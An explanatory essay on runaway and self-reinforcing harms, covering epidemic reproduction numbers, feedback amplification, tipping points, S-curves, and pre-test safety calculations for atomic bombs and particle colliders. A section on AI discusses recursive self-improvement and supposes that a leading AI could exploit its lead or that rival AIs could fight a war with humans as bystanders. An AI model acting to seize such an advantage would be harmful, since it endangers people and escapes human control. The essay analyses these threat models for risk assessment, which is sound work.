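# Self-reinforcing and runaway processes as a source of catastrophic risk

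## Three ways harm can grow

A self-reinforcing process grows faster as it gets larger. In an epidemic, infected people infect others, and in a wildfire, burning trees set fire to their neighbours. Bank runs and nuclear chain reactions work the same way. Such a process becomes a runaway process once it passes the threshold where amplification begins to outweigh damping, and it then grows until a limit or an intervention stops it. People who study the gravest dangers to humanity, from pandemics to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often describe them in these terms. Most everyday hazards, such as a car with a bad part, behave differently.

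### A faulty brake and an outbreak

Suppose a manufacturer sells 500,000 cars with a defective brake part. (The figures are invented.) Each year the part causes a crash in one car out of 50,000, and one crash in five kills someone. That makes ten crashes and two deaths a year. If the manufacturer had sold a million of these cars, the expected toll would be four deaths a year. Each year of delay in recalling the 500,000 cars adds two deaths. One crash doesn't make another more likely, because a brake failure in one car doesn't affect the brakes in others. The manufacturer can also calculate the worst case in advance. If all 500,000 parts failed, about 100,000 people would die, and the toll couldn't go higher because no other cars have the part.

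The Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 grew differently, because each patient could infect others. That September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the projections, cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The agency expected about 8,000 cases in the two countries by 30 September, and about 550,000 by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up the response and communities did not change their behaviour. Correcting for unreported cases raised those totals to 21,000 and 1.4 million. The rise from 8,000 to 550,000 is about a 69-fold increase, or a little over six doublings, in 112 days.

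In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, the report behind the projections, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues also modelled a response that would bring about 70% of patients into treatment units or other settings where they were less likely to infect anyone. In the model, reaching 70% was enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, but each 30 days of delay in reaching it roughly tripled the number of daily cases. In the brakes example, by contrast, a month's delay does the same amount of harm whenever it occurs.

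The projected half-million Ebola cases did not occur. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) records that Liberia had reported 8,012 cases by 27 December 2014, against the 226,000 or so projected for that date without further action. Sierra Leone had reported 9,409, somewhat more than the initial estimate of about 7,600. The gap in Liberia does not prove the model wrong, because the projection was for a situation in which nobody reacted, and people did react. It is harder to say how much of the gap their reaction explains. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue more generally in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that once a forecast has led people to act, its later accuracy is no longer a fair test of it. This problem rarely arises with a defective brake part, because most drivers who hear of a 1-in-50,000 risk keep driving until they receive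 a recall letter.

### Feedback, and the three kinds of harm

The outbreak contains a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Negative feedback dampens change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies change, as when melting snow uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more snow. A positive loop can be ruinous, since "positive" refers to amplification, not benefit. Most systems contain both kinds of loop. In an epidemic, infections cause more infections while immunity, quarantine and fear slow the spread, and the course of the disease depends on which effect is stronger at the time.

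Harm is *additive*, or linear, when its total is the sum of separate incidents, none of which makes the next more likely. It is *multiplicative* when its size is the product of factors such as exposure, failure rate and severity, none of which depends on the harm already done. It is *self-reinforcing* when the harm already done increases the harm to come.

The additive and multiplicative descriptions often fit the same hazard. Deaths from brake failure add up crash by crash, and their expected number is a product: 500,000 cars × 1/50,000 × 1/5 = 2 a year. The product form is most useful when several factors change at once. If the number of cars doubles, expected deaths double. If the failure rate and the share of crashes that are fatal also double, expected deaths rise eightfold, to 16 a year. Someone who tracked only car sales would miss most of that rise. Expected deaths then stay at 16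 a year until something else changes, because these deaths do not cause more brakes to fail.

Small differences grow in a self-reinforcing process. If each case in an outbreak causes two more, one first case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each case causes 2.2 more, a 10% increase, the tenth round brings 2,656. Harm from a faulty brake part doesn't compound this way, so a part that fails 10% more often kills 10% more people.

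| Kind of harm | Largest possible loss | Value of past data | Cost of acting late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Limited by the number of separate incidents that can occur | High where incidents are common, since averages settle quickly | In proportion to the delay |
| Multiplicative | The product of every factor at its maximum | Good until the factors leave their usual range, especially together | In proportion to the delay, at whatever rate the factors set |
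| Self-reinforcing | Wherever a limit or an intervention stops the process, which may be the whole population | Poor for averages, better for the pattern of extremes | Rises with the delay; waiting one doubling time roughly doubles the harm |

The column on past data needs the most justification, since insurers and regulators normally want to start with the record. Self-reinforcing processes tend to produce *fat-tailed* losses, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total, and this makes averages of past losses less reliable. According to Taleb and colleagues, 30 observations are a reasonable sample for estimating an average when the quantity follows the bell curve, but comparable reliability takes about 100 trillion when a fifth of the events account for four fifths of the total. The data set of historical pandemics they use has 72 entries.

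Taleb and colleagues estimate that pandemic deaths have a tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite. The real average must be finite, because a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are, but the average toll of past pandemics is still a bad guide to the next one. The historical record remains useful because, by their analysis, the rate at which larger pandemics become rarer is fairly stable, and 72 pandemics are enough to estimate it. They are more cautious about the intervals between past pandemics, since more travel and denser connections have changed the odds.

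Uncertainty about a growth rate also raises the expected harm. In the outbreak with two new cases per case, suppose epidemiologists think the true figure is equally likely to be 1.8 or 2.2. The tenth round brings 357 cases at 1.8 and 2,656 at 2.2. The average is about 1,500, well above the 1,024 cases at the middle value, because the high error adds more cases than the low error removes. Taleb and colleagues state that, in general, errors in growth rates lead on balance to higher expected casualties. A planner who waits for better data on an outbreak is therefore waiting while the expected harm is higher than under the best single guess and the outbreak is still easy to stop.

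### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

Writers on risk use the word "multiplicative" in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first comes from engineering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways each component of a system might fail, then rate each failure for its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it. They combine the three scores, usually by multiplying them, and use the result to decide what to fix first. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that one failure will cause others. The paper contrasts this method with system theoretic process analysis, which looks at interactions between components and at feedback loops between a machine and the wider system around it.

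Other writers, including Taleb and colleagues, call harm multiplicative when it spreads and compounds. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and co-authors estimated that, in 17 of the 24 hotbeds they studied, people under 65 had the same average daily risk of dying from the virus as from driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues dispute the estimate, but their main objection, which would hold even if it were correct, is that two hazards can carry the same risk for one person and very different risks for a country. They write of driving and the virus that "one is additive in the aggregate, the other is multiplicative". If a thousand more people under 65 died than usual, the cause would almost certainly be the virus, because car crashes do not set off other car crashes, so a sudden excess of a thousand road deaths is extremely unlikely.

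*How to Handle Hidden Exponentials*, an essay on the MIT Media Lab's website, likewise contrasts "multiplicative growth rates" with additive ones and lists epidemics, terrorism and climate change as dangers that compounding growth tends to drive. This usage is reasonable, since each round of an epidemic multiplies the last, but it is confusing in a discussion that also covers car parts, whose risk is also a product. From here on, "multiplicative" has only the engineers' meaning, a product of factors that do not depend on the harm already done, and "self-reinforcing" describes what Taleb and colleagues call multiplicative.

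### The claim that existential risks run away

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war or plague that killed a billion people would be an immense catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually recover what humanity had lost. The definition concerns only the outcome, so the damage could happen all at once, build up slowly or feed on itself.

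*Strengthening the Argument for Intrinsic AI Safety* makes the boldest version of the claim. The user avturchin posted it on 7 August 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It describes a generic existential risk as "a process that grows exponentially, and theoretically without limit", until it engulfs the Earth in a finite time. Its examples include pandemics, chain reactions, AI that improves itself, expanding black holes, strangelets (hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind) and "grey goo" (a swarm of tiny machines that would turn whatever they touch into copies of themselves).

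The post opens with a notice that it presents the strongest version of a view that is not avturchin's own. This optimistic view starts from the premise that existential risks arise from exponential growth, but adds that real growth nearly always follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If AI does the same, no single system pulls far ahead of the rest. Many AIs of similar ability then have to deal with one another and with people, which probably preserves humanity. The sentence about the generic risk sets up this argument, so it states the claim clearly but is weak evidence that anybody defends it in full. The post also lists criticisms that avturchin obtained from ChatGPT, one of which is that different existential risks may grow in different ways.

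The S-curve undermines only part of the bold claim. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) grants that every exponential flattens eventually and uses an epidemic as the standard example. Total cases level off once nearly everyone has caught the disease, which is too late to help those people. A process that follows a perfect S-curve can still do all the harm possible if it levels off high enough. S-curves therefore rule out growth "without limit", but not the more interesting part of the claim, that existential risks typically feed on their own effects.

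It remains an open question whether existential risks are usually self-reinforcing, and only a count of the known candidates can answer it. An asteroid on course for Earth, for instance, does not grow because of the damage it does, although the fires and famines afterwards might. It is also unclear how to model the processes that are self-reinforcing, since the threshold and ceiling can't be worked out from a growth rate alone.

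The last question is what follows for the regulation of AI, and counting how many existential risks are self-reinforcing does not settle it. AI could be a self-reinforcing danger even if most other existential risks were not, for example if AI systems sped up the research that produces better AI systems. Or nearly all existential risks might be self-reinforcing while AI's harms in practice remain separate incidents, like brake failures. A regulator needs to know which kind of harm AI in particular causes. A recall works for a faulty brake part because the remaining cars are no more dangerous after the tenth crash than after the first, and the manufacturer can still fix them.

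## How runaway growth starts, accelerates and stops

### The threshold

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose R is 0.9 and one infected traveller arrives in a city. On average the traveller infects 0.9 people, they infect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 more, and the round after that brings 0.73. The expected total, counting the traveller, is

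S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

The terms after the first add up to R times the whole sum, S, so S = 1 + R × S, which rearranges to S = 1/(1 − R). One case therefore leads to 2 cases in all when R = 0.5, 10 when R = 0.9, and 100 when R = 0.99.

*Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020) applies this formula to diseases that pass from animals to people but then spread poorly between people. It gives estimates of R that include 0.48 for Nipah virus and 0.73 for Lassa fever, so each infection from an animal leads to a total of about 1.9 human cases for Nipah and 3.7 for Lassa. Ebola's R of 1.5 to 2.5 is above the threshold of 1, so the sum has no finite value. A disease's R can also fall below the threshold. Smallpox caused epidemics for centuries, but *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* lists it in the 1960s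 and 1970s among the diseases whose chains of infection inevitably died out.

If R is 1.1, each generation of cases is on average 10% larger than the last, and the expected number of new cases in the hundredth generation is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. At R = 0.9 it is 0.00003, so the outbreak has almost certainly ended by then. Small changes in transmission matter far more near the threshold of R = 1 than well below it. Mummah and colleagues compare halving the number of infections from animals with halving transmission between people. Halving infections from animals halves total cases at any R below 1, while halving transmission between people cuts them by only 18% at R = 0.3 but by 82% at R = 0.9. The two measures are equally effective at R = 2/3.

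An R above 1 makes an epidemic possible but not certain, because the first few patients may happen to infect nobody. Let q be the chance that the chain from one case eventually dies out. If that case infects n people, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability qⁿ. The number n varies. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, then averaging qⁿ over every possible n gives

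q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

One solution is always q = 1, but when R is above 1 there is also a smaller one. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the general rule, which is to take the smallest non-negative solution. At R = 1.1 that is 0.824, so a chain started by a single case still dies out about 82% of the time. The 18% of chains that survive account for practically all the expected cases. In the hundredth generation they average about 78,000 new cases each, so almost no actual outbreak is close to the overall average of 13,800.

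The 82% chance of dying out depends on the Poisson assumption. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) assumes that patients also stay infectious for different lengths of time, which makes the chance 1/R, or 91% for an R of 1.1. Real transmission can be even more uneven. *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* cites analyses in which as few as 2% to 10% of infected people caused up to 80% of SARS-CoV-2 transmission. With spread about that uneven (a negative binomial distribution with dispersion 0.1), a chain with an R of 1.1 would die out roughly 98% of the time. The few chains that survived would average about 800,000 new cases in the hundredth generation.

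A run of failed outbreaks is therefore weak evidence of safety. Under the Poisson assumption, ten separate arrivals at R = 1.1 all die out 14% of the time. Arinaminpathy and McLean ask how likely each new arrival could still be to start an epidemic after many have failed. After 100 failures, the chance could still be 0.7%, because at that rate 100 arrivals in a row would fail about half the time. Further failures lower this figure slowly, but never to zero.

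### Amplification that ends by itself

Engineers and climate scientists write f for the fraction of any change that a feedback loop returns as further change. An initial change of one unit leads to f more, then f², and so on, so if f is below 1, the total change is 1/(1 − f) times the initial one. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that warms the air further. This loop roughly doubles the warming that carbon dioxide would cause alone, so f is about 0.5. Although the feedback is positive, each round of warming is about half the size of the last, and the process settles down.

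As f nears 1, the amplification grows from 10 at f = 0.9 to 100 at f = 0.99 and becomes very hard to predict. If scientists estimate f at 0.85 ± 0.1, the amplification could be anywhere from 4 to 20. The response also takes longer to arrive. At f = 0.5, the first four terms of the sum contain over 90% of the final change, while at f = 0.99 reaching that share takes about 230 terms. Someone who measured the change after 20 terms would have seen less than a fifth of it, and might well conclude that the system was stable and the push harmless.

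At f = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, without end. For f above 1, the formula gives a negative number, which is meaningless because the sum does not converge. The disturbance grows until something the calculation leaves out stops it. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to check that the atmosphere was below such a threshold.

Damping loops count as negative contributions to f, so a system can contain several strong positive loops and still be stable. In the climate, for example, the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates into space outweighs the amplifying loops, so human emissions alone can't set off a runaway greenhouse effect. They can still cause a great deal of warming, and the climate may stabilize at a very harmful temperature.

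### How fast the growth is

Past the threshold, the speed of growth depends on how strongly a larger process drives its own increase. A simple family of equations covers the main possibilities:

dx/dt = xᵖ

If a process of size x grows at the rate dx/dt = xᵖ, where p is a fixed number, its growth rate in proportion to its size is xᵖ⁻¹. If p is below 1, this proportional rate falls as x gets larger, although x itself keeps rising. If p is 1, the proportional rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the proportional rate rises as x gets larger.

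| Growth law, starting from x = 1 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 4.3 | 18 | 198 |
| p = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| p = 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The last row comes from solving the equation for p = 2, which is dx/dt = x², or dx/x² = dt. Integrating both sides gives −1/x = t + C. Since x = 1 at t = 0, C = −1 and x = 1/(1 − t). So x reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, when x becomes infinite. The same happens for any p above 1, with x becoming infinite at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 10 for p = 1.1.

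No population or fire becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the process before that date. It doesn't show what will happen instead. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people in a larger population could cooperate more effectively against hunger and other dangers, so growth would speed up as numbers rose. Their curve has a p of about 2 and becomes infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't expect an infinite number of people.

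*Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) recounts that the curve worked well for about three decades. It implied 5.0 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed 5 billion by 1987. For 2026 it gives more than 200 billion, against a UN estimate of about 8.3 billion. The curve failed mainly because it didn't account for families choosing to have fewer children. That change appeared first in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The population did not fall behind the curve until around 1993, so anyone who checked the forecast only against population totals would have noticed its failure about thirty years late.

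Economists call p an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when the level rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model AI progress, where shortages of computing power, data or human labour could keep p low. The model has the same three cases, with progress fizzling out when p is below 1, growing exponentially at 1 and accelerating above 1. To combine several loops, the paper multiplies the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then adds the strengths of the separate loops. Two loops with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 would each fizzle out alone, but together they total 1.1, so progress accelerates.

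This threshold is different from R = 1, although the number is the same. An outbreak whose R stays at 1.1 is a runaway process, but it grows exponentially, so its p is 1. An elasticity above 1 means the growth rate itself is rising. A process that is not accelerating in this sense can still double every three days.

### What a delay costs

During exponential growth, a delay multiplies the size of the problem by 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. If cases double every three days and health workers act 30 days late, cases will have doubled ten more times, making the outbreak 1,024 times larger. At the pace of Liberia's Ebola epidemic in 2014, the same delay would have multiplied cases by only 2.8 to 4.

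For the same reason, extra capacity makes up for little lost time. If cases double every three days, a hospital system that increases its beds tenfold fills up only about ten days later. Slowing the growth achieves more. If the doubling time rises from three days to six, cases multiply by 32 over 30 days instead of by 1,024.

Delaying control also adds cases below the threshold, but only a limited number. Mummah and colleagues give a formula for the total when control of transmission between people begins only after some generations of spread. If R is 0.9 and a measure halves it, each initial infection leads to 1.8 cases in total when the measure is in force from the start, 2.6 when it begins one generation late, 3.4 after two generations and 4.0 after three. Each further delay adds fewer cases than the previous one, and the total can never exceed 10. If R is 1.5 and the measure halves it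 to 0.75, the corresponding totals are 4, 7, 11.5 and about 18, and each further delay adds 50% more cases than the previous one. Halving R ends both outbreaks, but above the threshold there is no upper limit on the number of cases that delay can add until people to infect begin to run out.

The delay usually consists of several waits. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* distinguishes the times until patients seek care, investigators look into the cases, a response begins and confirmation arrives. Saving three days at any step before the response helps a health ministry equally, because the disease spreads during every step.

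### Tipping points

An epidemic starts to shrink if health workers push R back below 1, but some other systems do not return to their old state when people remove the cause of the change. Such a system can pass a tipping point, a level of outside pressure beyond which its own feedback carries it to a different stable state. For example, the surface of a thick ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. If warming melts the surface down into warmer air, the melting speeds up and may continue until little ice is left. Cooling the climate back to the temperature at which this began would not rebuild the sheet, because snow would then fall on lower, warmer ground.

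An equation with one feedback loop is enough to reproduce this behaviour:

dx/dt = c + x − x³

In the equation dx/dt = c + x − x³, x is the state of the system and c is the outside pressure. The term x amplifies small departures from zero, while −x³ damps large ones. With no pressure (c = 0), the system can rest at −1 or +1. If it starts at −1 and the pressure slowly increases, x at first creeps upwards, and the change is easy to undo. When c passes about 0.385, with x at about −0.58, the lower resting state disappears and x rises to about 1.15. Reducing c to 0.38 then hardly moves x. Even when c returns to zero, x settles at +1 instead of returning to −1. To bring x back down, c has to fall below −0.385. Physicists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*.

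As the pressure rises towards the tipping point, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which sometimes provides a warning. In this equation, the recovery rate falls from 2 at c = 0 to zero at the tipping point. Researchers look for such slowing in ecosystems and other complex systems, but it is useful only if the pressure builds slowly enough for them to measure it and respond. A sudden shock can also tip the system without any lasting change in pressure. At c = 0, any shock that moves x from −1 to just above zero sends it on to +1.

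### Ceilings, S-curves and the safety of AI

A runaway process ends when it uses up what it feeds on, when damping grows strong enough, or when somebody intervenes, as a stock exchange does by halting trading after a steep fall. The standard equation for growth with a ceiling is the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, then slows as x approaches K. The result is an S-curve.

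An epidemic has a ceiling because infectious people increasingly meet others who have already caught the disease. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* shows this in two simulated outbreaks, each among 50 people, one with an R of 1.5 and the other with an R of 2.5. Both stopped only because a large proportion of transmissions eventually went to people who had already had the infection. In the simplest model of a large, evenly mixed population, the share z who catch the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which gives 58% at R = 1.5 and 89% at R = 2.5. For a given R, a disease whose cases double every month reaches the same total as one whose cases double every three days, but it takes much longer, so people have more time to prevent that outcome.

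The S-curve argument for AI safety, that no system will pull far ahead of the rest, depends on the returns to greater intelligence eventually diminishing. Several limits could cause this. The number of possible solutions to search grows very rapidly as problems get harder, and the speed of light limits how large a fast computer can be. Chaotic systems such as the weather cannot be predicted far ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Achieving anything in the world also takes money, equipment and knowledge as well as intelligence.

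If progress saturates, the logistic equation implies that rivals eventually catch up. Suppose two AI projects follow the same S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and one is three early doublings ahead of the other. Under unlimited exponential growth, the leader would always be eight times ahead. On the S-curve, the follower is already at about 925 when the leader reaches 990. But when the leader is halfway up, at 500, the follower is only at 111, so the leader would have time to use its advantage if it wanted to. Rough equality at the ceiling also wouldn't determine how the AIs treat people, since several equally capable systems could fight a war in which humans were bystanders.

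Growth can continue after one S-curve levels off if another begins. Computing passed from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each technology escaped limits of the one before. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, capability rises tenfold a decade, which is exponential growth over the long run. If the ceilings rise only from 10 to 20 to 30, long-run growth is linear. Sustaining exponential growth this way therefore requires new technologies to keep arriving on time and to keep multiplying the ceiling. This has continued for a long time in computing, but AI may not follow the same pattern.

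Even growth that follows a single S-curve is safe only if its ceiling is below the lethal level. Imagine two patients, each infected with 1,000 bacteria that at first double every hour. A patient dies if the number reaches 1 billion. The ceiling is 500 million bacteria in the first patient and 2 billion in the second. After ten hours the first patient has about 1,022,000 bacteria and the second about 1,023,000, a difference too small for a laboratory count to detect. After 21 hours the first patient has about 400 million and survives. The second has more than 1 billion and dies, even though the growth has already slowed to half its early rate. A doctor who saw only the first ten hours could not tell the two patients apart and would be wise to treat both.

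A claim that AI is safe because its growth will level off therefore needs separate evidence about where growth will stop, and early growth data contain almost none. A claim that AI will cause extinction needs evidence too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people are widely dispersed and can adapt after severe disruption, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and recovery would also fail. A self-reinforcing harm could kill billions of people and still level off before ending humanity.

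### What the equations leave out

All of these equations treat R, f, p and K as fixed, but in practice they change. Arinaminpathy and McLean model an animal disease that must acquire several mutations before it spreads well among people. In one version, R stays at 0 or 0.1 until the last mutation raises it to 2. In a simulated run of that version, 6,173 separate introductions preceded an epidemic, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases. A health agency that estimated R from those outbreaks would have put it far below the threshold, and would have been right until the last mutation. If R rises in stages, including one at 0.9, larger outbreaks give some warning.

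A loop can also weaken as conditions change. Cunningham and colleagues note that an elasticity above 1 may later fall, so an acceleration in AI progress might not last. Similarly, the extra warming from lost ice diminishes once the ice that melts most easily is gone.

An average over different places can hide a runaway process. If R is 1.5 in one city and 0.1 in another, and nobody travels between them, the average is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. Yet one case in the first city leads on average to about 58 new cases in the tenth generation. Conversely, one badly affected city can pull a national average above 1 while the disease is dying out everywhere else.

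The equations above leave out how people react to what they see. Arinaminpathy and McLean acknowledge that their model omits the distancing and government action that large outbreaks would probably prompt. If people become careful when cases rise and relax when cases fall, R can hover around 1 for months, producing a long plateau rather than exponential growth or an S-curve. Reactions can also make matters worse. Depositors who hear that a bank is in trouble withdraw their money, which deepens the trouble. Firefighters who put out every small forest fire allow dead wood to build up, so the fire that eventually escapes them has much more fuel.

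## Chain reactions that scientists checked in advance

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb discussed Edward Teller's idea that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release energy and heat the surrounding air, so the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

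The best-known version of the calculation is a secret Los Alamos report from the following year, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Burning can spread only if fusion in the hot air produces energy faster than the air loses it, so they compared the two rates. Most of the loss comes from fast electrons, which give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The fire goes out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

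"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) used assumptions that overstated the danger where measurements were lacking. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about the most it could, and that all this energy stayed in the burning region. Even under these assumptions, the region would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, was lowest, at about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the 1945 test bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In a very large fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and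 carry off extra energy, so the burning should die out within a few hundred metres.

The report ends less confidently. It does not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn, and it warns that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

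Some of that work was done in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Bombs also heat the air to only a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety margin was smallest. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that the oceans could ignite only if the water had about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Even then, the bomb would have to be 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

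### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted five to six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers relied on lithium-6 and expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the fusion reactions produced very fast neutrons, which can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium. Tritium is an excellent fusion fuel, so the bomb had far more fuel than its designers expected. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies this as a failure of the model. The underlying nuclear theory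 was adequate, and the answer could be badly wrong without any error in arithmetic.

If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor of 2.5, the true safety factor at its lowest point would have been about 0.64 instead of 1.6, and the air could have burned at that temperature. LA-602 was better protected against such an error because it used the highest fusion rate thought plausible, while Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7's contribution would be negligible. But overestimating the rate of known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that nobody has thought to include, so LA-602 also checked the reaction of nitrogen with hydrogen, which an explosion over the sea could throw into the air as steam.

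### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

Particle colliders later raised similar fears. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists examined whether it could create a strangelet that would convert the Earth into strange matter. They also considered vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a violent enough collision might shift a tiny region into a lower one. That region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

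Nobody knew the relevant physics well enough to calculate these risks directly, so the safety studies relied on evidence from cosmic rays. These have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits matter at rest, so anything it creates flies onwards at great speed and may pass through the Moon harmlessly, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave its products moving slowly. One study for Brookhaven therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would absorb the strangelets and eventually explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, the study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

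The Moon's survival is much stronger evidence against a large risk than against a small one. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent notes that if RHIC were almost certain to cause a strangelet disaster, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. If the collider's chance of causing disaster were instead 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the most cautious assumptions would be 1, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore can't rule out a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the Earth, a risk few people would accept.

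Evidence about vacuum decay is harder to find, because we would first see the expanding region at the moment it reached us. Earth's long survival doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare, either. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if such a disaster typically struck every 10,000 years, everyone alive would be on a planet that had escaped by luck. This bias, called an observer-selection effect, arises because only survivors can collect the evidence.

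"How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" uses the date at which Earth formed to estimate the risk, because Earth's survival alone can't show that such disasters are rare. No one would be here to observe the alternative. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. In the paper's model, the probability of so late a date would be below 0.1% if disasters struck more than about once every billion years. The Brookhaven study suggested that nature triggers these events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would. Dividing the limit of one disaster per billion years by a thousand gives a collider risk of at most 1 in a trillion per year.

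Adrian Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* makes two objections to this figure. The first is that if the danger to planets is constant, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date is no evidence of how large the danger is. The date is informative only if the disaster could also have stopped the planet from forming. That is implausible for asteroids or strangelets but true of vacuum decay, where Tegmark and Bostrom most need the argument, since for the others they can also point to intact planets and very old stars. The second objection is more damaging. On its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven study supports a factor of only ten, not a thousand. The bound then weakens to 1 in 10 billion, unless somebody can show that those assumptions have less than about a 1-in-a-trillion chance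 of being true.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues generalise this problem. A safety study can give the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate and accounts for almost all of the total risk.

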